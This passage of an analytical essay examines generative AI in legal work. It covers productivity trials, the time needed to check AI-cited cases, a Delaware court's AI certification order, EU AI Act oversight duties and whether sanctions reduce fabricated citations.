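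The strongest evidence against Yuvaraj is the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which two AI tools, Vincent AI and o1-preview, both made law students much more productive on five of six tasks. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract or memo and analysing a complaint. Because assignment was random, differences in students' ability are unlikely to explain the gains.

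An invented example shows how much extra checking would cancel a large gain. Suppose a tool raises productivity by between 50% and 100%, and the whole gain comes as saved time. Ten hours of work would then take between 5 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes. That would leave between 3 hours 20 minutes and 5 hours for extra checking:

| Time to check each case | Cases she could check before losing the time saved |
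|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 to 30 |
| 19 minutes | 10 to 15 |

At 19 minutes per case, checking all 25 citations would take more time than the tool saved. At ten minutes, whether the lawyer saved time overall would depend on how much time the tool had saved. If she would have read most of the cases anyway, she would still save a lot of time. Yuvaraj's claim is therefore plausible for research with many unfamiliar citations, but the trial makes it doubtful for legal work in general. The trial does not show how much time lawyers would save if they had to verify every authority and look for missing ones.

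The burden of checking can also fall on other people. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that measuring only the user's productivity leaves out the work of judges, colleagues and others who have to correct unchecked output. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief may save three hours while her opponent and the judge spend five finding the errors.

### A sworn certificate in Delaware

Daniel An, who was representing himself against the company Archblock, asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to make it hand over documents. Will (2025), in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, found that he had cited real cases for points they did not support. He cited one for the court's broad discretion over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but that case did not involve discovery. She also could not trace two quotations to any case.

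An replied that he had paraphrased some of the quotations and that the cases still supported his argument. Will rejected this and denied his request permanently. She said she would have been inclined to let him try again if he had been honest.

In *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025), she required An to attach a sworn certificate to any later filing in the case that he prepared with generative AI. He had to:

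- confirm that he had used it;
- name the tool;
- identify the pages, paragraphs or sections created with it;
- confirm that a person had reviewed the text for accuracy and completeness, including whether each authority supported the point.

The last requirement clearly covers misdescribed cases, unlike the wording of New York's model rule. Identifying the AI-generated passages would also help a judge or opponent decide what to check first. But a person can swear to a review that missed an error, and requiring "completeness" does not give the reviewer a way to find a missing case. Certificates also depend on the signer knowing where the text came from. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* could not have disclosed the AI research in their outline because they did not know it was there.

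### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers the design of AI tools as well as their use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Act classes AI intended to help judges research, interpret or apply the law as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

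Awareness of bias may not be enough, since people who were warned about a biased writing assistant shifted their views as much as people who were not. The requirement that overseers be able to reject an answer also does little when nothing in the answer looks wrong.

Another part of the Act comes closer to what Williams wants, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. That could help a court choose a tool, although an overall accuracy figure would not show how many errors the court's judges catch. These duties also do not cover every tool that a judge's staff might use. The American orders withdrawn in 2025 involved ChatGPT and Perplexity, and a general-purpose chatbot may not count as high-risk if its developer did not intend it for judicial work.

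The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind. Even under the original timetable, courts would have had only about four months' experience of Article 14 by December 2026, which is too little to judge whether it works.

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that such policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift responsibility for its failures to the person overseeing it.

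Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead. His critique applies most directly to courts' own use of AI, since New York's court system chooses its employees' tools and could test how well those employees catch errors. It applies less easily to a lawyer who chooses her own software. Her work also gets some scrutiny from the opposing side, which many of the government decisions Green discusses may not get.

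### Whether sanctions and certificates reduce errors

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that the threat of sanctions makes lawyers check AI-generated briefs before filing. It cites a sanctions ruling and a court order requiring certificates. The ruling and the order show that courts are responding to errors, but not that lawyers are making fewer of them.

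A survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues offers limited support for the idea that bad experiences change behaviour. Students who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But students who check more often are more likely to discover fabricated citations, so the experience may not have caused the checking. The survey also relied on self-reports and did not test the effect of sanctions.

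Sanctions have not stopped the problem. Charlotin's list contains far more decisions involving American lawyers from the first nine and a half months of 2026 than from all of 2025, years after the widely reported penalties in *Mata*. Will's published warning to An did not prevent similar errors in *Leiske*, before the same judge, less than a year later. However, there might have been more errors without sanctions.

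The number of recorded cases can't settle the question, because it depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an error × chance that the error is recorded

Suppose the number of AI-assisted filings triples, a new rule halves the share with errors, and courts become twice as likely to record each error. The number of recorded cases would still triple (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though the rule had worked. Justice Maslow's requirement that lawyers report each other's hallucinations could similarly raise the count in his court even if it made errors less common. A fall in recorded cases would be just as hard to interpret, since lawyers might be removing only invented citations.

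AI use seems to have grown quickly. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. The exact figures are uncertain because, as Lebovits warns, such software often flags human writing and misses AI-generated text.

Penalties probably deter silent errors less than obvious ones. If, hypothetically, an invented case had a 30% chance of leading to the median recorded penalty of $3,000 and a misdescribed case had a 2% chance, the expected costs would be $900 and $60. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may matter more than the money, but it also depends on somebody finding the error.

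New York could test its model rule because some judges will adopt it and others will not. Researchers could draw random filings from both groups of courts, from before and after adoption, and check every authority. They would need to compare the change in each group, because judges who adopt the rule may already have had more trouble with AI errors. They should also count invented, misdescribed and missing cases separately, since the rule might reduce only the invented ones.
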